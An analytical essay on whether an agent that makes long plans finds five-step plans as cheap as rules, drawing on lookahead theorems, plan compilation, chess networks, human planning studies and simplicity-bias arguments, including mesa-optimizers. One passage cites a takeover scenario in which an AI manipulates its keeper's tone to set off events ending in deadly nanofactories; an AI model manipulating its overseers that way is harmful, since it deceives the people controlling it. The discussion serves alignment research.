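An agent that looks only a short way ahead can still do better than one that follows a simple rule. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that look ahead with agents that score each available action and take the highest-scoring one. Its central example has two actions, *a* and *b*, neither of which brings an immediate reward. Taking *b* allows a further action that brings a reward of *M*, while taking *a* rules out any reward. If the score ranks *a* above *b*, the scoring agent takes *a* and gets nothing. An agent that simulates one action further finds the reward after *b*,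 so it takes *b*. *M* can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much the scoring agent can lose. Similarly, someone fixing a dripping tap who rates each action by how much it slows the drip will tighten the handle rather than unscrew it, and so will never reach the washer.

Keeping several partial plans instead of one doesn't remove the problem. In a beam search, the agent keeps the *B* partial plans with the best scores so far. Wang and colleagues add *B* + 1 worthless actions that all score higher than the good one, so the search drops the good one at the first step.

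The theorem is weaker than its wording suggests. Wang and colleagues state that in environments like these, every policy based only on step-by-step scores gets no reward, but their proof assumes that the wrong action scores higher. A policy whose score ranked *b* above *a* would get the full reward with no lookahead. One can build an environment that defeats any given scorer, but no single environment defeats every scorer. Wang and colleagues also treat a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a scorer of this kind, but a chain of thought that compares possible futures doesn't fit that description.

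Their experiments suggest that real models fall into these traps. The models had to answer questions by following links through a database of facts, and the researchers planted first steps that looked good but led nowhere useful. Agents that scored one step at a time chose those steps 56% of the time, compared with 24% for agents with a short lookahead. When the researchers forced the right first step, the difference in accuracy between the methods disappeared, so most of the benefit of planning on these questions came from choosing the first step well.

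A longer horizon has limits of its own. Wang and colleagues also prove that for an agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps, there are environments where it loses at least

R × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The construction puts every reward one step beyond the horizon, so that good and bad actions look the same and the agent breaks the tie the wrong way. In a task of 101 steps, an agent that looks four steps ahead misses 20 rewards, and one that looks nine ahead misses 10. (In this result, *k* counts the first action too, so the two-action example needs a *k* of 2.)

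Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove a similar result about agents that choose experiments. An agent has to find out whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. It can run an easy test that is only slightly better than a coin toss, or build a precise instrument that takes several stages and reveals nothing until it is finished. If the agent judges actions by the information they yield within *d* steps, and the instrument takes *d* + 1 stages, the first stage appears to yield nothing. The agent therefore runs the easy test, and keeps choosing it for as long as it yields information.

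The cost can be very high. Suppose the horizon is five steps, the instrument has six stages that cost 3 units each, and each test costs 1 unit. Building the instrument and using it once costs 19 units. If the cheap test is right 51% of the time, reaching 99% confidence with it takes about 5,600 tests on average, which cost about 5,600 units. Making the cheap test less informative increases the ratio of these two costs without limit.

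An agent with a horizon of seven steps would solve this problem, but for every fixed horizon there is an instrument with one stage too many. Hassoon and Dredze built these examples to defeat such agents and don't claim that such cases are common in real science. Their proof also doesn't cover agents that put a separate value on gaining new abilities.

The proposed remedy is to estimate the remaining cost of reaching the goal, including the cost of any tools the agent still lacks. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by roughly the number of actions, whereas the estimate needs about one evaluation per available action. When the prerequisites form a chain or a tree, standard methods find the exact lowest-cost way to build the tools. In general the problem can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In a simulated test with two tools to build and a budget of 30 units,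 the planner with the estimate succeeded in all 100 trials at an average cost of 9.2. An agent that chose the next experiment by how much information it offered per unit of cost succeeded in none.

These results make it harder to treat a long planner as a short planner that keeps going. An agent that can see only five steps ahead may never start on a plan whose benefits come at step seven. An agent that regularly makes good hundred-step plans must have some way to judge situations far beyond any search it could run, and that judgement should help with short plans too. If it could estimate perfectly how far each action would leave it from its goal, it could compare the ten available actions at each step and take the best. A five-step plan would then take 50 comparisons instead of 100,000. That is still more than the single lookup a rule needs, but an agent that can rank ten actions so well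 nearly has a rule.

### Plans in an unpredictable world

So far, every action has had the result the agent expected. If each action can turn out in two ways and the agent wants a response ready for every case, a five-step plan needs 31 decisions and a hundred-step plan needs about 10³⁰. The agent could plan only for the results it expects and replan when something else happens. But if one step in ten has a result that forces it to replan, it will get through nine steps on average before that happens, and most of the work on a hundred-step plan will be wasted.

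In an essay on LessWrong, Barak and Edelman argue that this limits how much an AI could gain from superior long-term strategy. Weather forecasts, for example, get worse the further ahead they reach, and beyond some point the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple baseline such as the seasonal average. They expect many human affairs to work the same way. Skill would help most over intermediate time horizons, so an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would.

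They support this with test scores from the Swedish army, which were lower on average for the heads of large companies than for doctors. This is weak evidence because companies also choose their leaders for qualities that the tests don't measure, which would lower the average score even if intelligence helped a great deal. Edelman conceded in the comments that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

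Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory. The theory's standard results apply to systems that stay within bounds and settle into a stable long-run pattern, as the weather roughly does. She argued that wealth and technology have no such bound on the timescales that matter, and that their trends have continued for a long time. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple model captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Kosoy wasn't persuaded, and said that slow and fast processes run side by side, so an agent can base its plan on the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

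Another commenter thought the argument implied that people are already close to the best possible long-term planners, and that even a computer the size of Jupiter could hardly do better. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos showed that superintelligence was impossible, the same argument would show that humans were impossible. The important question is whether people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and chaos theory can't answer it.

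The argument from chaos works best against plans that need exact predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of an AI that says something to make its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, setting off a chain of events that ends in deadly nanofactories. No amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable. The argument is much weaker against plans that leave room for error. For example, a contractor who can't predict which day it will rain in October can still plan to have the roof on by September.

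The noise matters less for the claim about five-step plans, because Barak and Edelman are concerned with distant times and large numbers of people, not with the number of steps. If five steps take an afternoon, they usually fall within the range where thinking ahead helps, even if a hundred steps would not.

Noise also changes how a capable agent pursues distant goals. The planner that Wang and colleagues propose simulates three steps ahead by default, takes only the next action and then plans again, so that early errors of judgement don't spread through the whole plan. One participant in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay expected AI systems that work on their own for long periods to do much the same. On this view, a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by repeatedly working out how to reach the next point.

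An agent that looks five steps ahead before each of a hundred actions makes a hundred five-step plans. With ten possible actions per step, it would have to search 100,000 sequences before each action, or ten million in total, unless it found shortcuts or reused earlier work. Its success would be good evidence that it can make five-step plans, but it would never have designed a hundred-step plan in quetzal_rainbow's sense.

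## How repeated planning turns into habit

An agent that has searched 100,000 sequences to find a five-step plan can keep the plan and skip the search next time. Compilation means storing the result of repeated planning as a response that needs no new search. The plumber worked out how to fix taps as an apprentice, and now a drip triggers the whole routine. If a capable agent has compiled its short plans, quetzal_rainbow's claim is literally true of them, because they have become rules. This doesn't settle how many of its short plans an agent can compile, or what it does when none of them fits.

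### Storing a plan

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how a mobile robot that pushed boxes around seven rooms could reuse its plans. Its planning program, STRIPS, had a list for each action of the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action changes, and it searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. A new part of the system then generalized the plan. For example, a plan to push box 1 against box 2 and leave by a certain door became a plan to push any box against any other and leave by any suitable door. The planner could then use this generalized plan, called a macro-operator, as if it were one action.

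For each step, the system also recorded which facts had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. While the robot was moving, a second program checked these conditions and carried on from the latest step whose conditions held. This made the plan a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, take this step". In one run, a box blocked the door to the room the robot was meant to reach, so the program filled in the same general plan with a different room and sent the robot that way.

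Fikes and colleagues tested STRIPS on five successive problems, with and without stored plans. The second problem was much like the first but with different rooms and boxes, and stored plans cut the total time from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds. On the fourth, which involved pushing three boxes together, they cut the time from over 14 minutes to under 5. They saved only 29 seconds out of seven minutes on the third problem, which included a closed door that no earlier plan had dealt with. The fifth problem needed eleven steps. STRIPS solved it by joining two stored plans and couldn't solve it without them.

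A 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, says that two of its ideas still produce policies that beat the best current planners. These are replacing particulars with variables and working backwards from the goal. (The policies are the blogger's own work.)

Stored sequences can also help when a problem doesn't split into independent parts. On a Rubik's Cube, putting one piece in place usually disturbs the pieces already placed. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program that learned macro-operators, which are stored sequences of moves, for such puzzles. Each macro-operator puts one more piece in place. It may move the earlier pieces along the way, but it returns them to their places by the end. The program's strategies took no more moves than the ones people used.

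*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) uses the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube as an example. If one corner piece stays fixed, the first of the other seven can be in any of 7 places and 3 orientations, which makes 21 cases. Once that piece is solved, the next has 18 cases, and the ones after it have 15, 12, 9 and 6. The last piece is then already solved. In six of these 81 cases the piece is already where it belongs, so a player needs to store only 75 sequences of moves, one for each remaining case. She can then solve all 3,674,160 positions by looking up at most six sequences in turn, without comparing possible futures.

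Strategies of this kind produce longer solutions. On the full-sized cube, they typically take 50 to 100 moves, though every position can be solved in 20 or fewer.

### When remembering costs more than searching

In three of the five robot problems, stored plans kept STRIPS from exploring any branch that wasn't on the way to its solution. It still took two to six minutes to find each plan, and presumably spent most of that time proving that the conditions of a stored plan held.

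The more rules an agent stores, the more work it takes to check them against its situation. When no rule settled what to do next, Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, searched for an answer, then wrote a new rule (a "chunk") linking the facts that the search had relied on to the answer. The next time those facts held, the rule supplied the answer directly, but Soar also had one more rule to keep checking.

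Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the condition under which a learned rule is worth having: over time it must save more work than the agent spends testing whether it applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warns that in practice the rules may fail this test, which became known as the utility problem. As a formula, the average gain per decision is

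U = *s* × *f* − *m*

where *s* is the search a rule saves when it applies, *f* is the fraction of decisions where it applies, and *m* is the cost of checking it. Suppose that a stored five-step plan saves a search through 100,000 sequences, and that checking its conditions takes as much work as examining ten sequences. If the plan applies once in a thousand decisions, it saves 100 per decision and costs 10. If it applies once in 20,000, it saves 5 and still costs 10, so the agent would do better to forget it and search when the need arises.

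Minton's system, PRODIGY, estimated these drawbacks and benefits and learned selectively. Fikes and colleagues had already warned that a planner might be "swamped" by stored plans, and suggested dropping the ones it rarely used. Their own system deleted any stored plan contained in a longer one, which left two plans after the five problems.

### Training a network to do without search

A forward pass through a neural network takes the same amount of work however many situations the network has learned from, because the network doesn't go through its stored responses one by one. The work of matching therefore stops growing, and compilation is limited instead by how much a network of a given size can learn.

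The chess program AlphaZero learned through a loop that researchers call expert iteration. Its network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning. A search uses those suggestions to look ahead along the promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The next search starts from better guesses and finds still better moves, which are used to train the network again. In each round, the network learns to suggest immediately moves that the program previously had to search for.

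In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can learn to predict the results of a search. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15 billion examples. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict those estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to rate each legal move, about 30 on average, and plays the one with the highest rating. The agent in the earlier example chooses in the same way when it compares ten actions by how far each leaves it from its goal.

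The table compares the largest network to other programs, with and without search. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead scores about 91% against the weaker side, counting a draw as half a win. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | network names a move | 1777 | 56.1% |
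| AlphaZero | network rates the position after each move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | network with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | network names a move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | network rates the position after each move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | network with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | network rates each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, its teacher | search | 2711 | 99.8% |

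The puzzles test the claim almost directly, since most puzzles of this sort take only a few moves. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates finds the full sequence 95% of the time without any explicit search. It can't have memorized the answers, because only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data. Yet it fails 4.6% of the puzzles, while Stockfish fails 0.2%. Small failures like these add up over a whole game, and the network's rating is 412 points below Stockfish's.

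The strictest form of heuristic, in which a network picks a move directly from the position without comparing options, does worst. It solves fewer puzzles than the same program does when it rates the position after each move, and for AlphaZero the difference is 26 percentage points. Some comparison of future positions, even one move ahead, therefore seems worth keeping. The networks may also do some serial computation internally, so "without search" means only that no program outside the network searches. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%.

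Ruoss and colleagues report that their largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Part of the gap may arise because people tend to resign lost games, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at some of the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

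The network also had trouble in positions that were already won. Stockfish's estimates had been set to 100% for every forced win, however long, so the network often gave several moves nearly the same top rating. It had learned how good each move was, which isn't quite the same as having a plan, and it had no record of its own earlier moves. It could start on one winning line, switch to another and sometimes fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The robot's stored plan didn't have this problem, because its conditions showed how far along the robot was.

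Going by these failures, plans are easiest to store when the current situation is enough to determine the next step. They are harder to store when the next step depends on what the agent did earlier, and probably also when success depends on one exact sequence, as in a tactical combination. But the size of the gap is not fixed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes networks of similar size designed specifically for chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these play better than their own with less computation.

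### What people do with practice

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that experienced players look ahead more than beginners. They would be expected to look ahead less if practice only turned plans into habits. The study used an enlarged version of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three in a row, and searches the most promising lines of play, though it sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They estimated each player's planning horizon from the length of the best line in the model's search.

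Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated horizon grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and they also played faster. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. The players got slightly worse at scoring positions, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. The horizon also grew among 1,000 users of a phone version who played at least 100 games, but their scoring, which started out worse, improved.

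These horizons are inferred from a model that predicts 41% of moves. The estimates are four to six moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. They are lower if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, but they still grow with practice. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. When another thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they looked further ahead with more time but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

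Habit still has a place in this account. The better players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, especially the features the model uses to score a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise these features faster, so they can judge more positions in the same time. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes an older theory of chess skill, in which experts store typical groups of pieces together with the moves that usually go with them. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the four-in-a-row study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from such patterns or from looking ahead.

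Planning and habit can strengthen each other. Players seem to use the effort that habit saves to search further, much as STRIPS used its stored plans as parts of an eleven-step plan that it couldn't otherwise find. Similarly, an agent that makes hundred-step plans may find many five-step plans easy because its long plans are made of them.

### When planning is worth the effort

People also seem to plan only as much as a problem requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at puzzles with planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. At every level of difficulty, people's attempts best matched the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle.

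Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, turn this into a formula. An agent should choose how much to plan so as to maximise

expected reward − λ × planning cost

where λ sets how much the agent minds planning. The planning cost is the information needed to get from the agent's default behaviour to the plan. If the default is to pick among four directions at random, fixing one choice takes 2 bits, and fixing five takes 10. Ho and colleagues use a random default but allow for others, and a habit is a natural candidate. If practice has made the right choice the default 97% of the time, fixing all five choices takes only about 0.2 bits. In these terms, a five-step plan becomes as cheap as a rule when the agent would have done nearly the same thing anyway.

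Ho and colleagues tested the theory by timing people in mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 50 people solved 50 mazes. The planning effort calculated from the theory predicted how long they waited before their first move better than any of seven alternatives, including the length of the shortest path, but it explained only 12% of the variation between mazes. In the second experiment, 60 people were sometimes moved to a random spot in the middle of a maze. They took longer to react when, according to the theory, their existing plan covered the new spot badly. This effect weakened once Ho and colleagues allowed for how far the person had been moved, so some of the delay may be the time people took to find themselves on the screen.

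### Plans learned from other people

In the account so far, an agent first plans and then stores the result. A contrary view is that human long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from one another, and that it never grew out of reflexes and simple heuristics. A school-leaver who compares universities may be doing what people of her age are expected to do, without working back from any goal. On this view, someone who orders a cake a week ahead has learned that this is what people do. Learning this from reward alone would be hard, because the cake arrives a week after the order. The habits came to look like plans because, over many generations, people copied the habits of those who succeeded.

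The case for this view rests mainly on introspection, which is poor evidence of how someone made a decision. The view also fits badly with the four-in-a-row results, where people got better at looking ahead within five sessions of a game that no culture had prepared them for. But players learn the result of a board game within minutes, while the view is about plans that take months or years, where imitation may well matter more.

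If the view is right, it partly supports the claim, because an agent could run many short plans as rules that someone else had already worked out. A language model could pick up such plans from people's writing. But the view also weakens the claim. If long-term planning is a collection of separate habits, being able to organise the building of a house is little evidence that an agent would find an unfamiliar kind of five-step plan easy.

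### Unfamiliar situations

The contractor doesn't see a dripping tap as a planning problem because they have seen a great many taps. Compilation, which turns repeated planning into habit, makes quetzal_rainbow's claim about five-step plans true only when those plans are familiar, and quetzal_rainbow doesn't specify whether they are.

A few unfamiliar problems can account for most of an agent's computation. Suppose an agent can look up a stored plan for 99 problems in 100, but has to search 100,000 sequences to solve the last. If each lookup, sequence or comparison counts as one step, the agent averages about 1,000 steps per problem. If its judgement is good enough to find the new plan with 50 comparisons, as in the earlier example, the average is about 1.5. So even an agent with many habits needs to be good at planning for its short plans to take nearly as little computation as rules on average.

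How an agent generalises determines which situations are familiar to it. STRIPS could handle new rooms and boxes because it had replaced the old ones with variables, but it had trouble with a closed door. Most of the positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test games were new to the network, but it handled them well because they followed familiar patterns. Those patterns would not help if someone changed how the knight moves, but a program that searches could still work out the consequences of the new rule.

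People seem to plan less when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts quick, shallow simulation with a model of expert play that searches about five moves deep. That depth is an estimate from van Opheusden and colleagues' data on people who had played one game for hours.

The ability to make long plans also doesn't prove that an agent would find a short, unfamiliar plan easy. A hundred-step plan is rarely the same twice, so an agent that makes them must cope with some novelty, but only the order of the pieces may be new. A contractor can build a house unlike any other out of twenty routines that she has carried out many times. Her success shows little about how hard she would find a five-step routine that she has never used.

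An agent also has to recognize an unfamiliar situation before it can switch from habit to planning. The robot's stored plans came with explicit conditions, and when none of those conditions held, STRIPS went back to planning. A chess network has no such check, so it rates the moves in any position, even one where its ratings are wrong.

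## What makes a rule simple, and whether training prefers it

Training determines whether an agent ends up with stored responses, a planner or some mixture of the two. quetzal_rainbow was answering an argument that assumes training favours whatever is simple, and that rules are simpler than plans. But a program can be simple because it is short, because it runs quickly, or because training finds it easily, and a program that is simple in one of these senses may not be simple in another.

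### Short, quick or easy to find

A program's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. Its running time is the number of operations it performs before it answers. A short program can take much longer to run than a long one, as solvers for the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube show. With one corner piece fixed, a player has nine possible turns, and every position can be solved in at most 11 turns. The shortest solver to write tries every sequence of turns, shortest first, until one works. It fits on about a page but may have to try 35 billion sequences. A table listing the correct turn for each of the 3,674,160 positions needs no search but takes up about 11.6 million bits.

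| Program | Description length | Work to solve a position | Work to find the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | about a page of code | up to 35 billion sequences | almost none |
| Table of the right turn for every position | about 11.6 million bits | one lookup per turn | solve every position |
| Korf's 75 stored sequences | under 3,000 bits (at 11 turns or fewer each), plus a short program to use them | at most six lookups | find 75 sequences |

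Korf's method is short and quick because the cube lets a player solve one piece at a time. But someone still has to find the move sequences, and training a network is a way of finding programs.

Some programs are short and quick to run but very hard for a network to learn. One example is the rule "answer yes if the number of 1s in this string is odd." Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a network that tracks all the digits except one still does no better than chance, and partial progress doesn't improve its score. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a proof by Hahn and Rofin that functions this sensitive to their input are hard to learn for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can represent the rule, but only with weights so finely tuned that a small change to them breaks it.

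An exhaustive planner can be written as a short program, but it runs slowly. A long list of rules takes more space to write down but runs quickly. Rules may therefore be simpler than plans when measured by running time, but not by description length.

### Simple given what the agent already has

One common way to measure the simplicity of what a network does is to imagine rewriting its algorithm in an ordinary programming language and counting the length of the code. Carlsmith points out that the result depends on the language. Any general-purpose language A can run programs written in another, B, with the help of an interpreter, so the shortest programs for the same thing *x* satisfy

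K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*

where K is the length of the shortest program (its Kolmogorov complexity) and *c* is the length of the interpreter. Writers often ignore *c* because it doesn't grow with *x*. Carlsmith isn't sure that they can ignore it in arguments about what training selects, and it is a serious problem when the things to compare are a five-step plan and a rule. Both are short, and the interpreter may be thousands of times longer than either. In a language where "plan five steps ahead" is a single command, planning is about as short as a program can be.

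Carlsmith therefore often measures an algorithm's simplicity by how few parameters a network uses for it. A network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for other work. He finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity at all. He also warns against using "simple" to mean "likely in advance". If simple functions are just the ones that training is likely to produce, then "training prefers simple functions" is true by definition and doesn't help us predict whether training will produce rules or plans.

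For an agent partway through training, a new behaviour is simple if it adds little to what the agent already has. The conditional description length, K(rule | agent), measures this addition as the length of the shortest program that produces the rule when the program can use everything already in the agent. For example, a plumber can follow the instruction "swap the washer", but a novice needs the six or seven steps written out.

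Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a goal would add to a model. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a thousand trillion), any of which could serve as a goal. A 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing the model at a goal of ordinary complexity takes about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. He expects the details to be tricky, and doubts that one should rely on the picture of a goal as a pointer into a database.

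The same counting also applies to rules. If the agent has a planner and a good picture of the world, the goal "stop the drip" takes one label, or 50 bits. The rule "if the tap drips, turn the handle tighter" takes two labels, one for the situation and one for the action. Each exception, such as "if the handle is already tight, close the valve", takes another two. With ten exceptions, the rule takes up to 1,100 bits, while the goal still takes 50 because the planner works out the exceptions as they come up.

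A stored plan can be shorter still. If there are ten possible actions at each step, a five-step plan takes about 17 bits. An agent that faces only one situation would do best to store the plan instead of the goal. If it faces several, each plan needs a label for when it applies, which brings every stored plan to about 67 bits. A single goal that covers all of them takes fewer.

But a goal takes few bits to specify only if the agent already has a concept for it and a planner to pursue it. "A dry floor" is easy to point to, while "a repair that this customer will still be glad of in ten years" may have no label, so the agent would have to spell it out. Suppose that building a planner takes a million bits, and that each kind of task takes 1,050 more bits as a list of rules than as a goal. Then the rules are shorter in total until the agent has about 950 kinds of task to learn. These figures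 are invented, but they illustrate why the number of kinds of task matters. The claim that a bias towards simplicity acts before the network has any planning machinery may be right about an agent trained on a few narrow tasks. But an agent that already makes hundred-step plans in many domains doesn't need more bits to build a planner.

### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that if a task needs complicated behaviour, a program that searches for good actions may be the shortest way to specify it, so a preference for simplicity could favour search. The paper calls a learned program of this kind a mesa-optimizer. It only has to store how to search, which takes a shorter description than storing the right response to every situation.

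In the paper's maze example, writing down the correct turns takes more space as the maze gets longer, but a general method for finding a path stays the same length. Training that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce an agent that can solve any maze, even if it has only seen one. With two ways to go at each junction, the route takes one bit per junction. If a path-finding routine takes 2,000 bits, it is the shorter program only for mazes with more than 2,000 junctions on the route. For a maze with five junctions, the stored route is much shorter. A preference for short programs is therefore a good reason to expect planning on long or varied tasks, but a poor reason to expect it on a single short task. The paper also notes that simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

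It also offers a small model of how variety affects the choice. Training can put its effort into tuning responses or into building a search that tunes them later. Measure the effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies (complete ways of behaving) that are still in the running. If training has *P* bits to spend, the agent faces *N* situations that each need a completely different policy, and *f*(*x*) is what it costs to build a search worth *x* bits in every situation, then the best amount of search is the *x* that maximises

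(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose that each bit of search takes 100 bits of training and applies in every situation. With ten situations, using those 100 bits for direct tuning instead would give ten bits in each, so building the search is a waste. With a thousand situations, direct tuning would give only a tenth of a bit in each, and search is ten times better. The two break even at a hundred situations.

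The paper calls this a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played well in positions that were new to it because those positions shared patterns with ones it had seen. If a thousand kinds of dripping tap need only ten different repairs, *N* is effectively ten and tuned responses again have the advantage.

A short search program may also be hard for training to find. Networks learn by small adjustments, each of which has to improve performance or at least not harm it much. A partly built planner may be no more useful than no planner, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this the problem of reachability and leaves open how often training overcomes it.

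One reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, is that description length doesn't measure running time. Its extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until the list is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory, and the post suggests at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Whatever the network uses for search can't be used for a better policy, and the post argues that training doesn't favour short descriptions nearly enough to make up for this.

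Search may not even have a short description in a network without loops. A Python program can repeat an operation a thousand times with one extra line, but a forward pass needs another layer for each repetition, and every layer has its own parameters. A reasoning model partly avoids this problem because it runs the same layers again for every token it writes and can read what it has already written. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives this reason for expecting the ability to save and recall intermediate results to favour learned search.

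Commenters under the post disagreed about what counts as search. The post calls a program more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing. One commenter preferred to count any general method for turning a problem into a plan, and pointed out that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and very little on comparing complete solutions. The author agreed that people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, and called this "not very search-like". By that definition, the post is an argument against brute force, and it is much weaker against an agent that finds its five-step plans with 50 comparisons.

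Another commenter argued that training does favour behaviours with short descriptions, because they take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training that starts at a random point is more likely to end at one of them. The author answered with the counterexample of a network that is a single table of numbers. Almost every way of filling in the table has no description shorter than the table itself, so training would favour short descriptions only very slightly. But the commenter's claim was about behaviours that match only roughly, which the counterexample doesn't cover. Neither side offered a measurement.

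### Rules that take work to apply

So far, we have counted applying a rule as one lookup. That is fair for "if the tap drips, turn the handle tighter", since anyone can see a drip. "Do not deceive" is just as short, but applying it can take a lot of thought. Suppose a plumber cracks a pipe joint while replacing a washer and then tells the customer, truthfully, that the washer was worn. Whether he has deceived her depends on what she will conclude about the leak. To apply the rule, he has to predict how his words will affect her beliefs, and predicting the effects of actions is most of what a planner does.

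Many of the rules that people would like an AI to follow, such as "don't cause harm" and "respect the customer's wishes", add few bits to the description of an agent that already understands people. But the agent still has to work out what the rules require in each case, and an agent that does this well already has much of what it needs to plan five steps ahead.

Choosing which rule to apply can be harder than applying it. Psychologists often appeal to heuristics to explain how people cope with problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, call such explanations "dysfunctional" because a heuristic that is always quick will get some cases of an intractable problem wrong. It therefore solves a different problem from the one the psychologist set out to explain. They propose revising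 the account of which problem people solve.

According to a well-known theory in psychology, people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that suit their surroundings. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) formalized this theory to study how hard it is to acquire a good toolbox. In their version, each heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action, and a default action at the end. The agent takes the action paired with the first cue that holds, or the default action if none does. Another list of the same form, the selector, determines which heuristic the agent uses, and the whole procedure is easy to run.

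Finding the right lists is harder. With ten yes-or-no cues and five actions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to write a single heuristic that uses each cue once. That number alone doesn't prove the search is hard, but Rich and colleagues use complexity theory to show that no process can be guaranteed to find even a minimally adequate toolbox without astronomical resources. This holds for both learning and evolution, even if the toolbox develops along with its environment.

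In a follow-up, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) compare the toolbox with an agent that maximises expected utility. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is intractable in general, which is the usual reason for preferring heuristics. But they find that evolution could produce a maximiser tractably, while it could not be relied on to produce a good toolbox. The difficulty comes at the moment of choice for the maximiser, but beforehand, during adaptation, for the toolbox. The brute-force cube solver and the table of turns differ in the same way.

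These results concern methods that are guaranteed to succeed even in the worst case, and training offers no such guarantee. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned excellent chess heuristics from 15 billion examples without any proof that it would. Rich and colleagues also say they haven't shown the toolbox theory to be false, only that it doesn't explain where the toolbox comes from. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a set of rules must be easy to learn because each rule is easy to follow.

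### What experiments have measured

There is good evidence that networks tend to learn functions that are simple in some sense. Much of it comes from studies of which function a network learns when several fit the training data about equally well.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length. Their theory treats a network as if it were trying to send the labels of its training examples in as few bits as possible. It has to send the rule it uses and then correct the rule's mistakes, so apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the total is

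L(rule) + *N* × D(rule)

where L is the description length of the rule, *N* is now the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's inaccuracy costs. A short, rough rule wins when there are few examples. A long, accurate one wins when there are many, because it pays back its length a little with every example. For instance, if one rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per example, and another takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1, the longer rule becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples.

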